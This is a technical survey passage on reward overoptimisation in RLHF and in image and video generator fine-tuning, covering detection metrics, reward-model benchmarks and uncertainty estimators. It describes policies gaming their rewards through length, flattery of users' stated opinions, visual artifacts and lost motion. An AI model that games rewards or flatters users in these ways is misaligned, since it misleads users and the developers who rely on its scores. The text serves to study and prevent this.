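*GRPO-Guard* reports the closest match to Gao and colleagues' result. During Flow-GRPO training of an image generator, the proxy score kept rising while the combined gold score fell. The plot shows scores over training time, not divergence, so it doesn't show how many nats the generator could diverge before the gold score fell. *GRPO-Guard* traces the fall to PPO's clipping, which in flow models rarely restrains updates towards high-scoring samples. Gao and colleagues' setting lacks this problem, so part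 of the decline may reflect the optimiser more than the reward model.

*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the researchers trained a reward model on rated photographs and optimised Stable Diffusion against it. As an independent check on image quality, they used a gold score, which was the LAION aesthetics score set to zero if LLaVA could not find the requested object. With ordinary fine-tuning, the learned reward grew quickly, but the pictures no longer reliably showed what the prompt asked for. The paper gives gold scores only for finished models, so it doesn't show how quality changed during fine-tuning. *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024) varies the optimisation pressure by setting ever higher target rewards for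 Stable Diffusion. The images became more colourful and their quality deteriorated, but the researchers illustrated this with selected examples.

Best-of-n should be the easy case, since the formula for its KL divergence holds for images as well as text. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such curves for two fast image generators, measuring accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects, counts and colours appear in the image. Selecting with the paper's own reward model gave the highest accuracy at every $n$. Its lead over the best alternative grew with $n$, but became clear only from 16 samples on one generator and 30 on the other. The curves stop at 50 samples, or about 2.9 nats. In the worked example above, quality peaks at 4 nats, so an experiment that stopped at 2.9 would have shown only improvement.

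*Flash-BoN* (2026) reports what looks like overoptimisation within seconds. When ImageReward was used to choose among the candidates, the best image's ImageReward score rose from 0.33 to about 1.22 in the first batch, then hardly changed for the rest of a five-minute budget. The chosen images drifted towards one narrow style whatever the prompt. The paper attributes this to overoptimisation, but in Gao and colleagues' text experiments the proxy score kept rising as quality fell. The narrowing of style is stronger evidence of overoptimisation than the plateau, which may only mean that ImageReward was near the top of its scale.

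For fine-tuned image generators, the KL divergence that training can compute for the horizontal axis adds up the changes at every denoising step. This sum is at least as large as the divergence between the finished images, because different denoising paths can lead to the same image. A budget of 10 nats for a diffusion model is therefore not the same as 10 nats for a language model. Aouad and colleagues' bound should apply to both, since its proof treats responses as numbered items with rewards and doesn't rely on their being text. Whether image reward models also produce the decline in true quality that the bound leaves unexplained depends on how they score bad images at the top of their range, and nobody has measured that over a long enough range of $n$.

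## How does overoptimisation show up in the scores of text, image and video models?

The proxy reward usually climbs during training whether the outputs are getting better or worse. Outside an experiment, developers have no gold reward to compare it with, so to tell whether the outputs are improving they need scores that training doesn't optimise, judgements from people, or signs in the outputs themselves.

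### Substitutes for the gold reward

The cheapest substitute for a direct measure of quality is a held-out metric, often a second reward model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the optimised score and a held-out reward model's score as the degree of overoptimisation. Reward models use unrelated scales, so the gap means little without rescaling. One simple fix is to divide each score's change since the start of training by that score's standard deviation over the starting policy's outputs.

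Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, turned the gap into a single number. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the gold scores, which gives a curve $f$, and to the proxy scores, which gives a curve $g$. The degree of overoptimisation is then

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

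where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the furthest point tested. A perfect proxy has $\gamma = 0$. The team worked mainly on mathematics problems, where the share of correct answers can take the place of a gold score.

A large $\gamma$ doesn't prove that true quality fell, because the proxy may only be exaggerating a real improvement. Take the made-up gold curve from the previous section, $x(1-0.25x)$, which peaks at 4 nats, and a proxy that rises in a straight line, $g = x$. At 4 nats $\gamma$ is already 0.5, although true quality has risen all the way. At 5.9 nats, where true quality is about 5% below its peak, $\gamma$ is 0.68. A developer deciding when to stop therefore needs to know whether the held-out curve is rising or falling.

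Human comparison is more direct but more expensive. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO nine times, each time with a different reward model picking the preferred answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, then cast 12,190 votes on the results. Spread evenly, that is about 1,350 votes per model, enough to estimate a win rate to within about three percentage points. Measuring ten checkpoints of a single run that precisely would take slightly more votes than the whole experiment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the finished system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

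Shrinking diversity is another warning sign. A developer can measure diversity by generating several outputs for each prompt and averaging how much they differ. But optimisation narrows the outputs even when the reward is perfect, because the optimal policy moves probability towards the highest-scoring outputs as $\beta$ falls. The developer therefore still has to inspect the outputs to judge whether a drop in diversity comes from overoptimisation.

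The policy's hidden states, the intermediate numbers inside the network, may also help detect overoptimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared these states on eight overoptimised responses and eight normal ones, and found that the similarities among them differed clearly between the two groups. Sixteen hand-picked responses are weak evidence that a detector would work, especially since somebody had to recognise the overoptimised ones first.

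### Learned shortcuts in text

*On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) calls length one of the most common forms of reward hacking. Users tend to prefer long answers to concise ones, the reward model learns this preference, and the policy learns to write at length. Longer answers may also be better, so an increase in length isn't enough to show reward hacking. Evaluators therefore use length-controlled comparisons. One method is to fit a statistical model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length, then calculate the win rate it predicts for answers of equal length. If the ordinary win rate rises and the length-controlled one doesn't, the policy has mostly learned to write more.

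Other shortcuts are harder to predict. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Few people would think to track apologies in advance. Reading a sample of the highest-scoring outputs at each checkpoint is a crude check, but it can reveal patterns that no existing metric covers.

Flattery is harder to measure than length because it depends on what the user believes. If annotators tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the policy learns to agree with users. A developer can test for this by asking the same factual question several times, with the user stating a different opinion each time. If the policy agrees every time, it has learned to flatter, even if each answer scores well on its own.

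Many teams replace human voters with a language model that acts as a judge, but the judge has biases too. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, cited in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), found that language models recognise and favour their own text. This matters when one family of models both labels the training comparisons and judges the result, because a shortcut that works on the labeller will probably work on the judge. Judges also add noise. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify answers to harmful and harmless prompts as complying or refusing, and they blame its unstable verdicts for a statistically insignificant fit in their safety experiment.

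### Does a reward model's benchmark score predict overoptimisation?

Benchmarks for reward models may not reliably identify a bad proxy before anyone trains against it. RewardBench, the most widely used, measures how often a reward model scores a good answer above a bad one. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this kind of accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper behind LMArena's experiment, reports a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and fine-tuning results among the top reward models.

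Malik and colleagues built a harder successor with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most of them, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. One domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It penalises reward models whose scores differ more among the right answers than between right and wrong ones, a pattern that would soon train a policy to name the same colour every time.

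Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers each model selected from 16 candidates. Selecting the best of 16 gives a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats from the original policy, so this result supports using the benchmark to find reward models that are good at mild selection, but it doesn't test stronger optimisation.

The team also ran PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, and some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark then gave little or no improvement. The published figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't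 show any decline after the peak.

Kim and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores track overoptimisation. They measured $\gamma$ for 14 publicly available reward models, using best-of-n up to 1,024 samples, and compared it with the models' scores on 16 benchmark designs. A design like RewardBench's mathematics section explained only 3% of the variation in $\gamma$ for one of the two policies. That design paired human-written correct solutions with wrong ones from a version of GPT-4. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens, while machine-written step-by-step solutions averaged 407, so length or style could reveal which solution was correct. Rewriting the correct solutions with GPT-4o and taking the wrong ones at random from various models raised the figure to 82%. Using three correct and three wrong solutions per problem, all from a range of models, raised it to 94%. Restyling a single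 wrong answer in three ways worked much less well than collecting three wrong answers from different models.

The designs that best predicted $\gamma$ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One design with an $r^2$ of nearly 0.9 for $\gamma$ had an $r^2$ of 0.74 for PPO results, against more than 0.83 for the best design. Kim and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A simpler explanation is that they measured $\gamma$ with best-of-n, while PPO moves the policy to outputs that best-of-n would almost never produce.

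Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still score all the likely outputs almost equally, which makes the policy gradient tiny. Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own outputs for a prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

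Their experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several rewards, using a strong public reward model as the ground truth. An artificial reward that ranked outputs perfectly but had low variance improved the model much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Over the first pass through the data, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of which was designed to show the effect of low variance.

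A reward model's accuracy depends on which model wrote the outputs it is tested on. A reward model trained only on other models' answers was right on 76% of pairs from other models, but on 59% of pairs from the policy being trained. One trained only on the policy's own answers scored 63% on the first kind of pair and 66% on the second. Reward models like the first trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, yet a standard benchmark would rank them higher. In another experiment, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance and low accuracy produced the largest rise in proxy reward without a matching gain in true reward. A developer choosing a reward model should therefore measure its accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and measure it again as the policy changes.

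### One image generator, four rewards

The most systematic study of these symptoms in images comes from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens, for about 3,000 steps under four rewards:

- HPS, the preference score built on CLIP;
- GDino, which uses the object detector Grounding DINO to check whether the requested objects are there;
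- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt;
- HPS and GDino together.

They tracked these three scores and several others throughout training. Each run improved mainly on metrics related to its own reward. Training on GDino or ORM steadily raised the trained score but lowered HPS, the LAION aesthetic score and DeQA, which measures image quality. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered object correctness and agreement with the prompt. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another measure of agreement with the prompt) showed no consistent upward trend under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains. Results were similar for a version of Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters instead of 1 billion.

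The pictures differed in matching ways. HPS training produced vivid, oversaturated scenes, and the two alignment rewards produced simple, object-centred ones with less variety. All four rewards also caused structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head. None of the tracked metrics was designed to catch these errors.

Hong and colleagues then checked whether existing scorers could detect such errors. They collected 202 pairs of images, each pair with one clean image and one with artifacts for the same prompt, and counted which image each scorer rated higher, with a tie counting as half.

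| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
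| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

The accuracy column doesn't distinguish between two faults, frequent ties and a preference for the flawed image. GDino and ORM each gave both images the same score in about seven pairs out of ten, though when the scores differed, they favoured the clean image about three times in four. Because of the ties, training on them gives the generator little reason to avoid artifacts. The aesthetic score and MANIQA favoured the flawed image more often than chance would explain, so training on either could encourage artifacts. With 202 pairs, the results for HPS and DeQA are indistinguishable from guessing.

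The team's remedy, ArtifactReward, uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without changing its weights. The model is asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". The team used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question. An automatic procedure finds images that the current wording gets wrong, has a language model diagnose the mistakes and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that classify best. The question grew from one plain sentence into a set of instructions that mention lighting, object placement and blending errors and tell the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

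Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to their four training set-ups and to T2I-R1, an existing recipe that uses several rewards. They evaluated the results on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. Realism improved in every case. For the 1-billion-parameter model trained on HPS, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while aesthetics fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Its combined score, which gives consistency 70% of the weight, rose from 0.359 to 0.380. Among the models of that size, the one trained on GDino had the largest gain in combined score, from 0.329 to 0.382. On a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned model judges, the gains were consistent but small, around 1% to 3%.

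The WISE scores also complicate the diagnosis of reward hacking, because HPS training improved the 1-billion-parameter model's realism despite the artifacts, raising GPT-4o's score from 0.36. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same training lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and the combined score from 0.469 to 0.451. Training on HPS alone therefore lowered the combined score only for the model that started out better. A weak generator may gain so much from a flawed reward that its overall quality keeps rising even as new faults appear. Both benchmarks use models as judges, so neither establishes what people would prefer.

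*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports similar patterns in diffusion models. Under preference rewards, the images converged on recurring styles and colours. Under GenEval alone, backgrounds became simple or disappeared. These images could still show the requested objects correctly, so the GenEval score was accurate but incomplete. Adding HPS restored richer scenes, but the shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training.

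### When the held-out metric isn't independent

A held-out metric is useful only if its errors differ from the proxy's. In image generation, these errors often overlap. HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic score all build on CLIP, whereas ImageReward builds on BLIP, a different vision-language encoder. If a sixth finger on a hand barely changes CLIP's features, all three CLIP-based scorers are likely to miss it.

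Two scores that share a backbone don't necessarily move together, though. In the HPS run, the aesthetic score rose with HPS but PickScore didn't. Training the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on GDino, an object detector, also raised ORM, even though ORM is a vision-language model. Both are meant to check whether the requested objects are present. Before relying on a second metric, a developer should compare what the two scores are meant to measure as well as how they are built.

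Reward models can also overlap in their training data. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that answers dozens of yes-or-no questions about an image or video and adds up the answers with learned weights. For images, they fitted the weights to 24,000 human comparisons from the dataset behind HPSv2 and 20,000 from the one behind ImageReward. Anyone who trains a generator on VisionReward and checks it with HPSv2 or ImageReward is therefore using scorers trained on some of the same comparisons. If the annotators overvalued bright colours, a rise in all three scores would be weak evidence of improvement.

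An independent metric also becomes less reliable once developers use it to make decisions. Suppose a developer saves 12 equally good checkpoints whose scores on a held-out metric differ only through independent noise. The best score will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the true value on average. This is best-of-n sampling applied to checkpoints. Trying several learning rates and penalty strengths as well gives the developer more candidates to choose from, which inflates the best score further. Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint with one metric and reporting another, measured on fresh prompts. Xu and colleagues partly did this in their video experiments. They picked the checkpoint with the highest VisionReward score on validation prompts, then used other benchmarks and human annotators to judge it.

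Public benchmarks can also be overoptimised over time. Scores on RewardBench and its successor agreed more closely for Malik and colleagues' own reward models than for models from other groups. The team sees this as a possible sign that other developers had fitted their models to the older benchmark.

### Motion in video

A video can deteriorate in ways that don't show in any single frame. In *Video Generation Models*, a survey of fine-tuning methods, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) note that small errors in frames accumulate over time and that reliable supervision for temporal properties is scarce and expensive. Developers therefore rely on proxies and learned evaluators, which may be biased. The survey also describes a conflict between stability and expressiveness, since the easiest way to make a clip stable is to have little happen in it.

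VBench, a widely used benchmark, scores several properties of a video separately. Three concern motion: absence of flicker, smoothness, and dynamic degree, which measures the amount of movement. A still image shown for five seconds would score very well on the first two, so only a drop in dynamic degree would show that a generator had stopped producing movement.

Xu and colleagues' results show a loss of motion after they fine-tuned the video generator CogVideoX-5B with DPO on pairs chosen by VisionReward's total score. The total rose from 4.30 to 4.52. Within it, the score for preserving objects' shapes rose from 0.65 to 0.74, but the score for dynamic content fell by more than a third, from 0.053 to 0.034. Agreement with the text also slipped. Dynamic content contributes so little to the total that a developer watching only the total would have seen an improvement. The team then restricted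 training to pairs in which one video was at least as good as the other on every dimension. The total rose further, to 4.57, and dynamic content partly recovered, to 0.042. VisionReward produced both the training signal and these scores, so the scores can reveal a trade-off inside the reward but don't measure whether people would have minded it.

Video models can also lose motion without reward optimisation. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, to Stable Video Diffusion, a model that animates a still image. Dynamic degree halved, from 0.67 to 0.33, leaving the clips nearly static, but VBench's appearance score improved. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which measures how far generated clips are from real ones, also improved, from 396 to 323 (lower is better). Ye and colleagues cite earlier work which found that FVD responds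 mostly to the look of individual frames and hardly to temporal quality. A developer who sees motion decline during reward training should therefore fine-tune on the same videos without the reward, to find out how much of the loss the reward explains.

Ye and colleagues also produced the opposite failure, using a reward from a network trained to tell real videos from generated ones by how pixels shift between neighbouring frames. When they optimised this reward with few safeguards, VBench's motion score rose from 85.9 to 91.0, but its appearance score fell from 83.7 to 81.6 and FVD worsened from 396 to 503. They call this reward hacking. A separate motion score fell slightly, from 4.39 to 4.29, so the VBench gain may not reflect better movement.

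VBench's overall score did not reveal the problem. It averages nine measures, six for appearance and three for motion, so the gain in motion outweighed the loss in appearance and the overall score rose from 84.41 to 84.75. The complete version of the method, with safeguards against reward hacking, also scored 84.75, but its FVD was 402, compared with 503 for the first model.

A video generator can raise a frame-to-frame motion reward by making textures flicker, because flicker changes the image without anything moving. Ye and colleagues added a second reward based on tracking points through the whole clip, and dynamic degree rose from 68.5 to 75.9 on a scale of 100. They conclude that tracking points over time stops the generator from satisfying the frame-to-frame reward with superficial effects such as texture flicker. The result supports tracking points through the whole clip, but the experiment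 doesn't measure flicker separately.

There is less evidence on camera shake. VisionReward includes a question about whether the camera is steady, but Xu and colleagues' comparison of training methods leaves out the stability score that includes this question. Shake moves every pixel in the frame, so a measure of the amount of movement could count it as livelier motion. VideoReward's separate scores for visual and motion quality should help show when one rises as the other falls, but no published study appears to have tracked them through a deliberately overoptimised run.

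Image scorers are a poor substitute for video scorers on longer clips. In Xu and colleagues' tests, HPSv2 matched human preferences on 73% of pairs when the clips lasted up to two seconds, about as often as VisionReward. On six-second clips it matched them on 63%, compared with 72% for VisionReward. A held-out metric that worked on short clips may need to be validated again when the generator starts to produce longer ones.

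### Training collapse

Sometimes the outputs get worse because training has broken down. The clearest sign of this is that the proxy reward falls too, whereas overoptimisation raises the proxy reward while making the outputs worse.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with several algorithms. Training diverged with DDPO, while GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.20 to 0.96. Both used the same reward, so the reward can't explain the divergence. Too much noise in the sampler can also cause a collapse, as it did in *Flow-GRPO*. Trusting the reward model less would not have helped with either failure. The remedy is a more stable algorithm, a smaller learning rate or a better noise setting.

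A single training run can show overoptimisation followed by a collapse in all the metrics. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of training on HPS because the metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. Before the collapse, HPS rose while agreement with the prompt fell, which fits overoptimisation. A developer who compared only the starting model with the final one would find that every score had worsened and might conclude that the reward had never worked.

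### Reading the curves together

The table lists common combinations and the most likely fault behind each. A "held-out" metric has a different backbone, different training data and no role in choosing checkpoints.

| Proxy reward | Other measurements | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Held-out scores and human preference rise | Real improvement so far | Keep measuring, since the peak may lie ahead |
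| Rises | Held-out scores for the same quality fall, and people prefer an earlier checkpoint | Overoptimisation | Read or view the highest-scoring outputs to find the shortcut |
| Rises | Related scores rise, scores for other qualities fall | The reward covers too little | Ask people to compare whole outputs |
| Rises | Answers grow longer, and only the ordinary win rate improves | Length shortcut | Compare answers of similar length |
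| Rises | Video becomes smoother and more consistent, dynamic degree falls | Loss of motion | Fine-tune on the same videos without the reward |
| Rises | The metric used to choose checkpoints improves, a fresh one doesn't | Selection on noise or on shared errors | Use new prompts and an unrelated metric |
| Barely moves | Held-out scores barely move | Weak training signal | Measure reward variance on the policy's outputs |
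| Falls | Everything else falls too | Training collapse | Try another algorithm or a lower learning rate with the same reward |

Automatic scores alone are often not enough to distinguish overoptimisation from a reward that covers too little. Janus-Pro lost aesthetic quality when Hong and colleagues trained it on object detection, and whether that was a bad trade depends on how much users care about getting the right objects. People can settle the question by comparing complete outputs from two checkpoints without knowing which is which. The most informative comparison is between the latest checkpoint and the last one before the held-out score started to fall, which requires saving checkpoints often enough that the earlier one still exists.

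## How can a reward model's uncertainty be estimated?

Held-out metrics and human comparisons reveal overoptimisation only after the policy has changed. An uncertainty estimate could warn of it earlier, for each output as the reward model scores it. The reward model returns two numbers, a reward $r(x,y)$ and an uncertainty $u(x,y)$, and a developer can form an interval from $r-cu$ to $r+cu$, where $c$ sets the width. The estimate helps against overoptimisation only if $u$ is large on the outputs the reward model overrates.

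Suppose three reward models each predict the probability $p$ that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B. If all three predict 50%, they agree that people are split. If they predict 5%, 50% and 95%, the average is still 50%, but the models disagree about what people want. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimators from ETH Zurich, separates the two situations with a standard identity for the variance of the annotator's choice $Y$:

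$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \mathrm{Var}_k[p_k] + \mathrm{mean}_k[p_k(1-p_k)].$$

The variance of the models' predictions $p_k$ is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the average of $p_k(1-p_k)$ is the aleatoric part. The two parts add up to 0.25 in both cases. All of it is aleatoric when the models agree, while 0.135 is epistemic and 0.115 is aleatoric when they disagree.

The table lists the main estimators. $K$ is the number of scores that an estimator compares for each output, and $d$ is the number of features that feed the final layer.

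| Estimator | Uncertainty $u$ | Cost of scoring one output | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Standard deviation over $K$ reward models | $K$ full passes, with $K$ models in memory | Epistemic |
| Small heads | Standard deviation over $K$ heads | One pass, then $K$ small networks | Epistemic, for the heads only |
| LoRA adapters | Standard deviation over $K$ adapters | $K$ full passes, with one model in memory | Epistemic |
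| Monte Carlo dropout | Standard deviation over $K$ random masks | $K$ passes through the layers after the dropout | Epistemic, approximately |
| Bayesian linear head | $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$ | One pass and about $d^2$ multiplications | Epistemic, for the last layer only |
| Mean-and-variance head | Predicted standard deviation | One pass | Aleatoric |
| Quantile reward model | Distance between predicted quantiles | One pass | Aleatoric |

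### Ensembles, large and small

The most common approach is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. The members start from different random seeds, and developers often give each one its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. If the members score an output $r_1,\dots,r_K$, then

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(r_k-\bar r)^2}.$$

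The members of an ensemble should learn similar scores where comparisons are plentiful and make different guesses where they are scarce. With few members, though, the estimated variance of their scores is rough. Hahami and colleagues give its relative error as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ for $K$ members, which is about 71% for five. The same formula gives 100% for three and 32% for 20. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) point out that the memory a large ensemble uses could hold one bigger and probably better reward model.

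A design that needs less compute freezes one language model as a backbone and trains only small networks, or heads, on its features. *RewardUQ* trains 20 two-layer heads. Heads trained on the same features and comparisons can easily end up alike, so the loss penalises each head for moving far from its own random starting weights.

The heads' disagreement can't reflect anything the backbone's features leave out. If a correct proof and a fluent wrong one have identical features, each head gives them the same score, so $u$ is also the same. Gleave and Irving, cited in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), found that ensembles of linear heads on a shared backbone improved calibration, but their disagreement was only weakly related to the reward model's error.

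Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ throughout the network. It leaves each weight matrix fixed and trains a correction, or adapter, that is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The *RewardUQ* ensemble had eight such adapters. They take little memory, but scoring each output requires running the whole network once per adapter. Zhang and colleagues say this can become a serious bottleneck during PPO.

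### Putting the members on a common scale

An ensemble's spread is a poor measure of uncertainty until its members' rewards share a zero point, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Suppose one member scores answers A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 12 and 11. Both predict a 73% chance that people prefer A, but the formula gives $u \approx 7.1$ for each answer.

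The offset can also cause real disagreement to lower the estimate. If the second member scores B at 10 instead of 11, the two members now disagree about how much worse B is. But B's $u$ falls to about 6.4, because its two scores, 1 and 10, are closer together than 1 and 11.

*RewardUQ* solves this during training by adding a penalty on $(r_k(x,y^+)+r_k(x,y^-))^2$, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and says that developers often overlook it. If the members are already trained, a developer can have each one score the same fixed set of outputs for a prompt, then subtract each member's average from its scores. In the original example, both members then score A at 0.5 and B at −0.5, and $u$ is zero.

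The size of a point is less arbitrary, because under the Bradley–Terry model a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. But an ensemble member that trained for longer may have become more confident and spread its scores more widely. Dividing each member's scores by their standard deviation removes that difference, but it also removes any real disagreement about how strong the preferences are.

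### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random fraction of a layer's values to zero at each training step, and developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on while the reward model scores the same output $K$ times, each with a different random mask. The mean of those scores serves as $r$ and their standard deviation as $u$.

*RewardUQ* applies this method to the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO. It places dropout just before the policy's output layer, draws 20 masks for each output, and tests dropout rates from 1% to 10%. A higher rate generally widens the spread even when the data stay the same, so a developer should check $u$ against actual errors before drawing conclusions from its size.

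### The Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head needs only one score per output, because it derives uncertainty from what the training comparisons covered. A frozen network turns a prompt and output into a feature vector $z$, and the reward is $\theta^\top z$. The developer starts by assuming that the weights $\theta$ are normally distributed around zero with variance $1/\lambda$. After training, a method called the Laplace approximation describes the remaining uncertainty about $\theta$ with another normal distribution, whose inverse covariance is

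$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i} w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

Each comparison adds to $H$ along the direction in which its two outputs differ. Its weight $w_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the predicted preference, so comparisons with $p_i$ near 0.5 count most. *RewardUQ* leaves the weights out to save computation.

Take two features and $\lambda = 1$, and leave out the weights. Suppose the data hold 99 comparisons, and in each one the outputs differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. Then

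$$H = \begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A unit feature vector in the well-covered direction, $z=(1,0)$, has $u=\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, while one in the other direction, $z=(0,1)$, has $u=1$. A policy that starts to increase or decrease the second feature therefore moves in a direction with ten times the uncertainty. Reducing that $u$ to 0.1 would take 99 more comparisons between outputs that differ by one unit in the second feature. With the weights included, each comparison counts for at most a quarter as much, so it would take at least 396.

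The unweighted $H$ does not depend on the annotators' choices, so $u$ is the same whether they split evenly on all 99 comparisons or were unanimous. This estimate therefore captures none of the aleatoric uncertainty.

The difference between two scores can also be much less uncertain than either score. The outputs $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ each have a $u$ of about 1, but their difference, $(1,0)$, has a $u$ of only 0.1, because their uncertainty comes from a feature they share and cancels in a comparison. Fine-tuning mostly compares outputs for the same prompt, so adding up the two separate uncertainties can make the reward model look much less reliable than it is for that purpose.

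Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula, $u = b\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1}z}$, but build $M$ from the feature vectors of all the training outputs instead of the differences within pairs. If a feature is always equally present in both outputs of a pair, the comparisons contain no information about its weight. Using $H$ gives such a feature a large $u$, but using $M$ gives it a small $u$ if it appears often in the training outputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that their $u$, plus a constant, bounds the reward model's error with high probability, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network, which no real reward model has.

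### Predicting the spread of opinion

The estimators so far treat an output's reward as a fixed number that the model estimates with error. A mean-and-variance head instead lets the reward vary, as it might from one person to another. It predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each output, and the preference probability is the average of $\sigma(R-R')$ over draws $R\sim\mathcal N(r,s^2)$ and $R'\sim\mathcal N(r',s'^2)$.

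The noise pulls predictions towards one half. A two-point lead means an 88% preference without noise, but only about 73% if both outputs have a standard deviation of 2. A one-point lead without noise also gives about 73%. More votes on that pair can't distinguish these two cases, so the model has to infer which one applies from patterns across many pairs.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) puts several of these heads on one backbone and trains each on a random share of the comparisons. To score an output, it uses the mean from the head that predicts the smallest standard deviation $s$. This is risky on unfamiliar outputs because a head can predict little noise without having seen enough data, so the rule may pick the most overconfident head.

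Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, drops the assumption of a normal distribution and predicts quantiles. The training data are numerical ratings $l$, not comparisons. To predict the quantile $q$ at level $\tau$, the model minimises

$$\ell_\tau(l,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(l-q) & \text{if } l\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-l) & \text{if } l<q.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.9$, guessing too low is penalised nine times as heavily as guessing too high by the same amount, so the best guess is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. Dorka trained linear layers on features from a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters to predict 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. A second network takes the prompt as input and outputs a weight for each attribute, and the final quantiles are weighted averages of the attributes'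 quantiles.

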